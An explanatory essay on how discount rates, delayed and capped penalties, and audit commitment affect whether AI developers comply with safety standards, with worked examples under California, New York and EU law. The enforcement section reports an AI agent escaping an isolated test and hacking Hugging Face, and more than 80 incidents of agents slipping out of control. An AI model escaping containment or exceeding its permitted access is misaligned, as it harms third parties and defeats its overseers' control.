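# Whether regulatory safety standards hold when AI firms discount future harms

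## Background: standards, discounting and short-sighted firms

A safety standard for AI developers is a minimum level of care or testing, or a maximum level of risk, that a regulator announces and can enforce. Meeting it takes time and money immediately, while most of the losses that give a developer reason to meet it would come later, such as a fine after an investigation, a lawsuit after an accident, or the accident itself. A developer that gives little weight to later losses may decide that meeting the standard isn't worthwhile, even if the penalties are nominally large. How serious this problem is depends on how companies value the future, which losses they bear, and whether they expect the regulator to enforce the standard.

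### What a standard requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, these laws centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for handling severe risks. Such duties mostly leave the developer to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

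Two proposals from September 2026 go further, though neither was law. OpenAI asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

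Under a gate of this sort, a statute might cover every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Before release, an independent assessor gives the model a fixed set of tasks to measure how much it would help someone with basic training plan a biological attack. If the help exceeds a stated level, the developer must add safeguards and have the model tested again. A developer that releases the model without a pass, or cheats to get one, owes a penalty. The developer bears the assessor's fee, the engineers' time and the weeks of lost sales before release. The penalty for cheating comes only after someone discovers the cheating, perhaps years later, and the harm the test was meant to prevent may come later still.

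### Present value

To compare costs now with losses later, economists convert both into today's money. Bakija (2015), in *A Primer on Discounting, Climate Change, and Intergenerational Equity*, explains the conversion with a bank account. At 10 percent interest, $100 grows to $110 in a year and $121 in two. So $121 due in two years is worth $100 today, because $100 is what a saver would have to put aside now to have it. In general:

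PV = FV / (1 + r)^n

PV is the present value, FV the future sum, n the number of years until that sum arrives, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the decision-maker marks down later gains and losses. Discounting is also often expressed as a discount factor, 1/(1 + r), which is the weight today on one unit received a year from now. The factor is 0.97 at a rate of 3 percent and 0.87 at 15 percent.

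Suppose a harm of $1 billion will happen in ten years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, its present value is $744 million, which is $1 billion divided by 1.03 to the tenth power (1.344). At 15 percent, the divisor is 4.046 and the present value is $247 million. If a precaution costing $400 million today would certainly prevent the harm, someone who bears the whole loss would buy it at 3 percent but not at 15 percent. The decision changes at a rate of about 9.6 percent.

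The further away a loss is, the more its present value depends on the discount rate. At 3 percent, the present value halves roughly every 23 years; at 15 percent, it halves every five. If the harm is only a possibility, the decision-maker multiplies the loss by its probability before discounting. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion in ten years therefore has a present value of about $74 million at 3 percent and $25 million at 15 percent.

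### What rates companies and governments use

A discount rate of 15 percent is close to what large companies report. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected figures from the conference calls on which managers brief financial analysts. Their research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs of transcript from 2002 to 2021 and recorded a discount rate only where a manager stated the minimum return the firm required of its projects. The mean across 2,728 observations from 1,284 firms was 15.7 percent, and 90 percent of the observations fell between 8 and 27.5 percent. Firms' own estimates of their cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect, averaged 8.4 percent in the same data.

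Some of that difference arises because many firms leave head-office overheads out of a project's projected cash flows and demand a higher return to make up for it. Among firms that count all overheads, the average rate was 11.5 percent, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with a government's rate. These rates also include inflation, while governments usually quote theirs without it. At 2 percent inflation, 11.5 percent is about 9.3 percent after removing inflation. The sample also overrepresents big listed companies, so it is weak evidence about young AI laboratories.

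Younger firms use much higher rates. Greenfield and Partnoy (2025) report in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities* that some start-ups discount at 30 percent or more, and that venture capitalists typically use rates between 30 and 70 percent.

A social discount rate is the rate suited to decisions made on behalf of everyone, including people not yet born. There is no agreed figure. The economist Frank Ramsey and the philosopher John Rawls both argued against giving people's interests less weight merely because they live later, which suggests that the part of the rate that reflects time alone should be zero. The US Office of Management and Budget, which tells federal agencies how to weigh costs and benefits, moved to 2 percent in 2023. It rescinded that guidance in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and returned to its 2003 version, which has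 a base rate of 7 percent and a second set of estimates at 3 percent.

| Discount rate | Who might use it | $1 billion in 10 years | $1 billion in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US agencies under the 2023 guidance | $820 million | $673 million |
| 3% | US agencies, lower rate in the 2003 guidance | $744 million | $554 million |
| 7% | US agencies, base rate in the 2003 guidance | $508 million | $258 million |
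| 11.5% | Large firms that count all overheads | $337 million | $113 million |
| 15% | Large firms, roughly the average stated rate | $247 million | $61 million |
| 30% | Some start-ups | $73 million | $5 million |

Greenfield and Partnoy attribute companies' lower position in the table to the market for capital. Investors can put their money elsewhere, so a company has to promise them at least what they would earn there, and its projects have to return at least that much. Governments can borrow more cheaply and depend less on investors' goodwill. Start-ups pay the most for capital because so many of them fail. This explanation doesn't require executives to be careless or greedy, since a conscientious finance department would arrive at much the same discount rate.

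### The gap as a harm in its own right

An externality is a cost that a decision-maker imposes on others without bearing it. The usual remedy is to make the decision-maker pay, through fines, taxes or damages. Greenfield and Partnoy argue that part of the externality remains whenever the payment comes late.

Greenfield and Partnoy's example is Boeing, whose two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Suppose that ten years earlier the company had known exactly how likely the crashes were and had expected to pay the full value of every life, at $10 million each. Discounting at 7 percent, it would have spent up to about $1.7 billion to prevent them. At a social rate of 1 percent, it should have been willing to spend up to $3.1 billion. Greenfield and Partnoy call the $1.4 billion difference a "second-order" externality, because it remains after the law has dealt with the ordinary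 one. Even if the families received every dollar owed to them, nobody would compensate for the loss from skipping precautions that cost between the two figures, which society would have wanted but a rational company would not have taken.

They suggest raising damages to cancel the discounting. For a $10 million loss ten years out, they put the corrected judgment at $17 million (the formula gives closer to $18 million). Where courts are unlikely to raise damages this way, they see the gap as an argument for subsidies or direct safety mandates, and a pre-release test is one such mandate.

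The size of the gap depends heavily on the social discount rate. The gap in the Boeing example disappears at the US government's base rate of 7 percent.

A more basic objection is that high corporate discount rates may reflect risk, not impatience. Bakija calculates that, after inflation, US shares returned 6.5 percent a year between 1871 and 2012, and long-term government bonds 2.5 percent. On the standard account, the extra four points compensate shareholders for the risk of heavy losses. If so, a company that discounts at 7 percent may care about the future as much as a government that discounts at 1 percent, but have riskier projects. Thilo Kuntz, a professor of corporate law, raises a related worry in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Limits of Aligning Corporate Law With Environmental and Sustainability Regulation*. He agrees that private investors use much higher rates and shorter horizons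 than public authorities, but thinks that an artificially low rate for favoured projects would distort a company's analysis of risk.

Corporate data give this objection some support. Summarizing their own research in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) put the average gap between discount rates and the cost of capital at 3 percentage points, and find it larger at firms with little competition, tight finances or unusual risks of their own. Many managers also told analysts that a high, steady hurdle rate stops executives from using shareholders' money to expand the business for their own benefit. Used this way, the hurdle rate is a budgeting rule that has little to do with how much anyone at the firm cares about what happens in 2036.

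I think the objection is better as an explanation of where high rates come from than as a defense of using them on safety spending. Bakija points out that a choice that reduces risk should have a lower discount rate than a safe investment, sometimes even a negative one. In his example, a person faces a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cut their consumption from $90,000 to $10,000. Insurance against it pays out $8,000 on average, but under his assumptions about risk aversion the person should be willing to pay up to $11,600, an expected return of minus 31 percent. A precaution against an AI disaster looks more like that insurance policy than a new product line. But according to Gormsen and Huber, most firms use a single discount rate for everything, and a firm that requires a 15 percent return on safety spending is evaluating insurance as if it were a risky investment.

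The measured rates are hurdle rates for investment projects, and they do not show how a company values a possible fine. It may use the same rate, or its lawyers may handle the fine without any formula.

### Harm to others and losses to the firm

So far we have assumed that the company pays for all the harm it causes. Often it pays for only part, and that may then be a bigger problem than discounting.

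Suppose the developer in the earlier example expects to pay a fifth of the $1 billion harm in ten years, or $200 million, in fines and damages. Society, discounting at 3 percent, values the whole harm at $744 million today. The developer, discounting at 15 percent, values its share at $49 million. Of the $695 million difference, $595 million arises because four-fifths of the harm falls on other people, and only $99 million comes from the developer's higher discount rate. If the developer expected to pay nothing, its discount rate would make no difference, because a lower rate gives more weight only to losses the firm itself bears.

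Firms can have a reason to invest in safety even without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the supplier gains from investing in safety. Part of the later harm therefore affects the supplier's revenue today, which matters even to an impatient firm. But this incentive does not protect third parties harmed by a model that its paying customers find satisfactory.

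### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People call companies short-sighted for at least three different reasons, and a penalty works differently against each.

A firm with a **low discount factor** looks ahead but discounts later losses steeply. At an annual discount rate of 15 percent, a fine due in ten years counts for about a quarter of its face value. Because the firm still considers future losses, a regulator can in principle influence its decisions by making the fine four times larger or collecting it sooner.

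A myopic firm picks whatever pays most in the current period and gives later periods no weight, so quadrupling a later fine does not change its choice. Its response to a penalty therefore depends heavily on how long a period is. A firm that plans by the product cycle may react to a penalty due in nine months that a firm planning by the quarter would ignore.

**Managers or investors who expect to leave.** A company may last for decades even if the people running it plan to leave sooner. Consider a manager who discounts future losses at only 3 percent a year but has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, and who stops caring about the company's losses after leaving. Each year of delay multiplies the weight the manager gives a loss by 0.8/1.03, or about 0.78. A $1 billion loss ten years away therefore counts as about $80 million, roughly as it would at a discount rate of 29 percent. Owning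 shares can reduce the problem, because if buyers foresee the loss, the share price falls before the manager sells. Shares help less when outsiders cannot see the danger, which is a realistic worry for risks inside an unreleased model.

### Commitment and the order of moves

The regulator makes choices over time too, and three terms from economics describe its position.

In a leader-follower model, also called a Stackelberg game, one side chooses its policy first, after working out how the other is likely to respond to each option. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for example, a regulator sets minimum safety levels, and two companies then decide how much to invest. One company builds a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it to a particular use. If the minimum for the second company is too weak, the first may cut its own safety spending, making the finished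 product less safe than it would be with no rule. Better-chosen minimums can raise safety and leave both companies better off. A regulator that assumed the companies would not change their behavior would fail to predict either result.

Commitment is a regulator's ability to bind itself now to what it will require and enforce later. The leader-follower model assumes the regulator has this ability. Without it, the regulator's announcement is closer to a forecast of its own behaviour, and the developer has to decide whether to believe it.

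Time inconsistency is the usual reason to doubt that a safety standard will hold. A plan is time-inconsistent when it was the best one to announce but is no longer the best one for its author to carry out. Suppose a regulator announces that no model will go on sale without passing the biological-attack test, hoping that developers will build in safeguards from the start. A year later, a developer finishes a model that narrowly fails. It is too late to influence the model's early design, customers are waiting, and a waiver may now look better than a ban, even to an official who cares a great deal about the future. A developer that expects the waiver has less reason to build the safeguards.

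## When a firm complies if the penalty comes late

Even if the regulator keeps its word and never grants a waiver, a developer may do better by breaking the standard when the penalty is late or unlikely enough. Economists commonly use a test for whether a violation is worth the risk, and adding one term to it accounts for the delay.

### The compliance condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice. In his theory, which he meant to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as much as robbery, people offend when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money elsewhere. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

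EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. The offender keeps Y either way, but pays f if convicted.

A risk-neutral firm cares about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. For such a firm the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Let G be the immediate gain from violating, compared with complying, and let F be the penalty. The firm then complies if G is no larger than p × F. Becker's formula puts no date on the punishment. If the firm pays T years after the violation, it multiplies the expected penalty by its discount factor, δ, once for each year of waiting:

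G ≤ δ^T × p × F

For a pre-release test, G is the cost of the test plus the profit from selling sooner. The probability p is the chance that someone discovers the violation, the regulator brings a case, and the case succeeds. If each step has an 80% chance of success, p is only about 0.51.

Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping the test and faces a 0.5 probability of a $400 million penalty. The expected penalty is $200 million, so if it would come immediately, the developer complies whatever its discount rate. If it would come after five years, a developer that discounts at 3 percent a year values it at about $173 million ($200 million divided by 1.03^5) and still complies. At 15 percent, roughly the average rate that Gormsen and Huber found among large firms, the expected penalty is worth about $99 million, and the developer skips the test.

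A firm complies only if its discount rate is below 14.9 percent. A firm using 11.5 percent, the average among companies that count all their overheads, would value the expected penalty at $116 million and comply. For firms this close to the threshold, a small change in their lawyers' estimate of p could change the decision.

The condition applies to a firm that treats the penalty as a price. Becker allowed for differences in people's willingness to break the law, and a company whose engineers refuse to skip a test may comply even when it would profit more by violating.

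### Raising the penalty, the probability or the speed

A regulator can raise the right-hand side of the condition in three ways. The table shows the present value of the expected penalty after each change to the example. The firm complies if this value is at least $100 million.

| Change to the example | Firm discounts at 3% | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $173 million | $99 million | $54 million |
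| Penalty doubled to $800 million | $345 million | $199 million | $108 million |
| Probability raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | $259 million | $149 million | $81 million |
| Delay cut from five years to one | $194 million | $174 million | $154 million |

Doubling the penalty doubles its present value at every discount rate. Shortening the delay raises the present value only slightly for a patient firm but nearly triples it for a firm that discounts at 30 percent, so faster penalties matter most for the developers that are hardest to deter. The smallest fine that would deter the firm that discounts at 30 percent is $743 million if it comes after five years and $2.8 billion if it comes after ten.

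A regulator can't raise the probability p above 1, so there is a limit to what raising it can achieve. In the example, even a certain penalty of $400 million after five years would not make a firm comply if it discounts at more than 32 percent.

For a risk-neutral firm, raising p by a given percentage has the same effect as raising F by that percentage, but the regulator's costs differ. Raising p takes more investigators, technical staff and court time, whereas raising F takes a change to the statute, and the fine itself only transfers money. Becker concluded that if offenders respond only to the product of the two, the cheapest policy combines a tiny probability with an enormous punishment. For example, a 1% chance of a $20 billion fine has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a $400 million fine.

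Becker cites studies of seven felonies in US states, which usually found that the probability of conviction affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk rather than being neutral to it. But evidence about burglars and car thieves is a poor guide to how a company with a legal department behaves. A stronger objection to combining a tiny probability of punishment with an enormous fine is that few firms could pay the fine.

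Delay weakens deterrence more when the violation continues. Suppose that, instead of a single $100 million, the developer gains $40 million at the end of each year until the penalty arrives and forces it to stop. Over five years, those gains are worth $183 million at a discount rate of 3 percent, more than the expected penalty of $173 million, so even the patient firm violates. At 15 percent, the gains are worth $134 million and the expected penalty $99 million. If the regulator acts after one year, the firm complies at either rate, because the gain is below $40 million and the expected penalty is above $170 million. A fine that grew with each year of violation would reduce the problem, but a fixed maximum would not.

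### Why a myopic firm ignores a delayed fine

A myopic firm has a δ of zero, so it ignores any penalty that comes in a later period, even one of $400 billion, and violates for any positive gain. But it doesn't discount a penalty due in the current period. It compares the $100 million gain with the expected fine, p × F, as any other firm would, so an even chance of an immediate $200 million fine is enough to make it comply.

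A late fine can deter even a very impatient firm, but it has to be huge. At a discount rate of 70 percent, the top of the range that Greenfield and Partnoy give for venture capitalists, a fine due in five years would have to be about $2.8 billion to deter the $100 million offence in the example.

Both firms ignore the $400 million fine, so they look the same from outside. If a legislature multiplies the fine by ten, only one of them will change its behaviour. Making firms pay sooner changes the behaviour of both, which is the appeal of requiring developers to post a bond before release.

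### Firms that fail before they pay

A company that has gone out of business pays no fines. If a developer has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of surviving five years to pay a penalty. Its managers can therefore multiply the expected penalty by 0.59 as well as discounting it.

In the example, the firm that discounts at 3 percent now values the expected penalty at $102 million instead of $173 million, and barely complies. It behaves like a firm that is certain to survive and discounts at 14.4 percent, because 1.03 divided by 0.9 is 1.144. The firm that discounts at 15 percent has an equivalent rate of 27.8 percent and values the expected penalty at $59 million.

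This adjustment can count the same risk twice, because a start-up's 30 percent discount rate may already include the chance of failure. An exit also doesn't always cancel the debt, since the buyer of a whole company usually takes on its liabilities. The adjustment fits best where a developer spends borrowed or invested money much faster than it earns revenue, and would have few assets left if funding stopped.

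### Firms that owe more than they own

A firm can also survive until the penalty comes and still be unable to pay it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can lose only what they have. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on making it safe.

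Shavell's result depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than the required care. Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking.

Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm 1 percent of what it could pay, so a firm with less than $5 billion in assets will skip it. Under the negligence rule, the precaution removes the firm's whole 2 percent exposure, so the firm takes it once its assets reach $2.5 billion. Shavell finds more generally that firms with very few assets take too little care under both rules, but that the negligence rule starts to work at a lower level of wealth.

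Delay raises both thresholds. If a firm pays five years after the decision and discounts at 15 percent, it takes the precaution under the negligence rule only if it has about $5 billion. Under strict liability, it would have to stand to lose $10.1 billion, which is more than the accident costs, so no firm would take the precaution, however rich.

A safety standard backed by fines resembles the negligence rule, because a developer that complies owes nothing. It has a further advantage when harm is very large, because a fine for skipping a test only has to exceed the gain from skipping it, while damages have to match the harm. In the worked example, a fine of $402 million is enough at 15 percent, even if the test exists to prevent a disaster costing a thousand times more. This advantage holds only if the regulator discovers the violation and collects the fine before the disaster.

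With the chance of failure and the limit on assets included, the condition becomes

G ≤ (s × δ)^T × p × min(F, A)

where s is the probability of surviving each year and A is what the firm will own when the bill arrives. A developer with $1 billion, facing a certain $5 billion penalty in five years, counts only the $1 billion. At 15 percent that is worth $497 million today, a tenth of the penalty's face value. A firm able to pay in full would have to discount at 59 percent to care so little.

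A legislature can't offset limited liability with a bigger fine, as it can ordinary discounting. Raising the penalty in that example from $5 billion to $50 billion would change nothing. Limited liability also defeats Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous fines, because with a $1 billion ceiling, a 15 percent discount rate and a five-year delay, p has to be at least 20 percent to deter a $100 million violation. Owners can lower the ceiling further by paying themselves dividends or by putting the risky work in a subsidiary with little money.

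Catastrophic harm weakens the penalty further, because the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could exceed any industry's ability to compensate. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits nuclear operators' liability to the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get some money quickly, but it doesn't reduce the damage from a meltdown. If an AI disaster cost $500 billion and the developer had $50 billion in assets, the developer would pay at most a tenth of the cost, apart from its own losses in the disaster. It might pay much less, because customers and lenders would probably leave at the same time.

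Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies and criminal penalties. He also points to direct safety regulation, which works best when a firm must take the required steps before starting the activity, as it would under a pre-release gate. He says the weakness of such regulation is that a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm its activity can be expected to cause, so it may continue an activity that isn't worth the risk.

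### Maximum penalties in current law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can recover it, by bringing a civil action, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A large developer risks the penalty if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement, or doesn't follow its own safety framework.

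Amendments signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million, and $3 million for any later one, down from $30 million. The state's Attorney General can seek these penalties from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act also gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules.

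The EU's AI Act allows far more severe penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Both state laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. At that threshold, a $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue. For a leading developer with an illustrative $20 billion in annual revenue, the same penalty equals 26 minutes of revenue, New York's $3 million penalty equals 79 minutes, and the EU maximum of $600 million equals 11 days.

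The last column of the table shows the result of applying the compliance condition to each maximum penalty for this $20 billion developer, assuming a 50 percent chance of the full penalty, a three-year delay and a 15 percent discount rate.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who seeks or imposes it | Share of annual revenue | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court | 0.005% | $0.33 million |
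| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Attorney General | 0.005% | $0.33 million |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Attorney General | 0.015% | $0.99 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | European Commission | 3% | $197 million |

Discounting hardly matters for the state laws, because even a developer certain to pay at once would lose no more than $1 million for a first violation. That may be enough to enforce cheap duties such as publishing a document. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had promised. Writing up an assessment could well cost less than the expected penalty.

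Breaking a safety framework to release a model sooner, however, could earn a developer more than the penalty would take away. Each day of delay costs the $20 billion developer about $55 million in sales. If a tenth of that were profit, the gain from avoiding one day's delay would be more than five times the maximum first penalty. Whether penalties outweigh larger gains depends heavily on how a court counts violations. On the table's assumptions, it would take about 300 violations to outweigh a gain of $100 million.

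Delay greatly weakens the EU fine as a deterrent. The largest gain from non-compliance that the fine outweighs falls from $300 million if the firm pays immediately to $197 million if it pays after three years and $74 million after ten.

### How long enforcement takes

None of these laws has a long record, but their start dates alone delayed enforcement. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,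 and an open letter was urging it to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, which is a problem with p, the chance of detection. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, criticised the EU for finding out from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should raise p without changing the fine.

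California moved faster after the same incident. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that an AI agent had escaped an isolated test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure. But T in the compliance condition runs until the company pays, and trials and appeals can add years.

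### Costs that fines leave out

SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Attorney General instead sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, plus restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to stop the alleged practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

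The civil penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one million misled users instead, the total would be $5 billion.

Becker's formula assumes the offender keeps the gain, so making a firm surrender its profits changes the condition for compliance. If the developer in the worked example had to hand over its $100 million along with the $400 million fine, its expected loss at a 15 percent discount rate would rise from $99 million to $124 million, and it would comply. Surrender alone is a weak deterrent, however, because a firm that might escape, or that would return the money years later without interest, still expects to profit.

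Court orders and market bans can cost a firm more than any fine. If the $20 billion developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, two months off that market would cost it about $667 million in sales, more than the maximum fine. A ban also takes effect when the authority imposes it, so the firm can't treat it as a distant cost. But the authority has to be willing to cut off the model's users too.

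Customers may punish a company sooner than a court does. In *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law firm Steptoe mentions lost goodwill among the risks of breaking SB 53. In the worked example, a 10 percent chance of promptly losing $50 million in profit adds $5 million to the expected cost, enough to make the firm that discounts at 15 percent comply. A myopic firm would also count this loss if it fell in the current period. But customers can react only to violations they hear about, and they may not care about dangers to other people.

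Private suits add further costs, which usually come late. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just by what an industry usually does. A published safety standard can therefore count against a developer that ignored it, even if the standard was voluntary. SB 53 lets employees sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting dangers, but they can win only injunctions and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Those suits affect p more than the sum a developer stands to lose, because protected employees are more likely to report a violation.

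Some lawsuits name executives as well as companies, as Florida's suit over ChatGPT does with OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). An executive's own money adds little to what a large company can pay. But personal liability can still change whether the company complies, because a manager who plans to leave before the company pays a fine would remain liable after leaving.

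## What a binding standard does to firms that look only at the present

A safety standard usually lasts for years, and the regulator can tighten it or change how often it checks. A developer therefore makes a series of decisions, and the regulator can try to influence today's decision by announcing what it will do in later years. Whether that works depends on how far ahead the developer looks.

### A model with several years

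Suppose that every year the regulator sets a standard s, the amount the firm must spend on safety that year, and an audit rate p, the probability that an auditor checks. The firm sees both before choosing how much to spend. An audit detects any shortfall, and the firm then pays a fine F in the same year. The regulator uses part of the fine to do the missing safety work. Safety spending brings the firm no revenue.

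The firm will spend either exactly s or nothing. Spending more earns it nothing, and spending slightly less exposes it to the same fine as spending nothing at all. It compares the cost of meeting the standard with the expected fine, and complies if

s ≤ p × F

This is the earlier compliance condition with no delay. With a fine of $100 million, an audit rate of 25 percent supports any standard up to $25 million. The regulator moves first, so it can calculate and set the lowest audit rate that supports the standard, which is s/F.

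The table shows a three-year plan and what a myopic firm does under it.

| Year | Standard | Audit rate | Highest standard the audit rate supports | Myopic firm spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 25% | $25 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $30 million | 25% | $25 million | $0 |
| 3 | $50 million | 60% | $60 million | $50 million |

The firm violates in year 2 because the regulator raised the standard without auditing more. The tougher regime in year 3 doesn't affect that decision. The firm would also still comply in year 1 even if everyone knew that the regulator would close in year 3.

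### Why promises about later years add nothing

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) study games of this kind, in which the leader plans over the whole game and the followers maximise only their immediate reward. One of their examples is a government setting a tax rate for a group of companies. At each step, the companies' behaviour depends on current conditions and the government's current policy.

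A regulator therefore gains nothing by committing to future standards when firms look only at the present. If each year's spending depends only on that year's rules, the regulator can choose the best rules each year, and the total will be the same as if it had fixed them all at the start. Waiting is better if the regulator learns along the way which tests matter.

The argument still holds if one year's safety work affects the next. The regulator then has a reason to plan ahead, but its best plan at the start remains the best one later, because no firm's earlier behaviour depended on a promise. Kańska and Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2021), in *Dynamic Stackelberg duopoly with sticky prices and a myopic follower*, found the same pattern in a market where a leading firm plans over an infinite horizon and its rival is myopic. The outcome was identical whether the leader fixed its whole plan in advance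 or responded to prices as they changed.

Time inconsistency is not a problem with a myopic firm, but the regulator also loses a way of influencing it. A game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) shows how large an immediate penalty then has to be. Two firms race to develop AI and choose safe or unsafe work in each round. If the rival works safely, a firm earns 1.0 from safe work and 2.4 from unsafe work. If the rival works unsafely, the figures are 0.6 and 2.0. Unsafe work therefore earns 1.4 more in either case, and its only drawback is a risk that builds up and matters later. A myopic firm ignores that risk and always works unsafely. To change its choice, a regulator would need an expected penalty of at least 1.4 in the same round.

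Myopia makes a firm's compliance costs easier to learn. A regulator that doesn't know these costs could vary the audit rate and see when the firm stops complying. A myopic firm has no reason to disguise its costs, but a forward-looking one might violate a standard it could afford, hoping the regulator will conclude that the standard is too expensive and relax it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) points out that long-lived participants generally won't volunteer information that others could use against them later.

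### Committing to this year's audits

Even when a firm looks only at the present, a regulator gains from committing itself to an audit within the current year. Suppose the standard requires $25 million of safety work, which prevents $80 million of expected harm, and an audit costs $20 million. If the regulator were sure that the firm would comply, it would rather skip the audit, but the firm won't comply if it expects no audit.

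When neither side can commit, both randomise. The regulator audits 25 percent of the time, which makes the firm indifferent between complying and violating. The firm violates 25 percent of the time, which makes the regulator indifferent between auditing and not auditing, because the expected harm, a quarter of $80 million, equals the $20 million cost of an audit. The regulator's expected loss, counting harm and audit costs, is $20 million a year.

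Suppose the regulator can bind itself to audit 25 percent of the time. The firm is still indifferent, but a very slightly higher rate would make it strictly prefer to comply. The regulator can therefore get compliance every year for about $5 million in expected audit costs. It doesn't audit any more than before, and the firm is no worse off. The whole gain of $15 million comes from the regulator giving up the option to skip an audit.

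von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a version of this result for an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over several periods. One of his applications is the theft of nuclear material. The inspector commits to a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. The inspector uses the same probabilities as without commitment, but the other side now obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates in every remaining period until it has carried out all the violations it planned.

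His model assumes that firms look ahead, and the result changes if they don't. Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two years, the fine equals the gain from a violation, and the firm plans at most one violation. His formula gives a one-in-three chance of inspection in the first year. A forward-looking firm complies in that year because waiting is as profitable as violating now: if the inspector uses up the inspection, the firm can violate safely in year 2. A myopic firm places no value on a later violation. It weighs only a two-thirds chance of keeping the gain against a one-third chance of an equal fine, so it violates immediately.

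To deter the myopic firm in year 1, the inspector must inspect it with a 50% chance. Half the time, this leaves no inspections for year 2, and the firm violates. With the forward-looking firm, the inspector runs out and the firm violates only a third of the time. A regulator with a small, fixed number of audits therefore gets less compliance from a myopic firm than from a forward-looking one.

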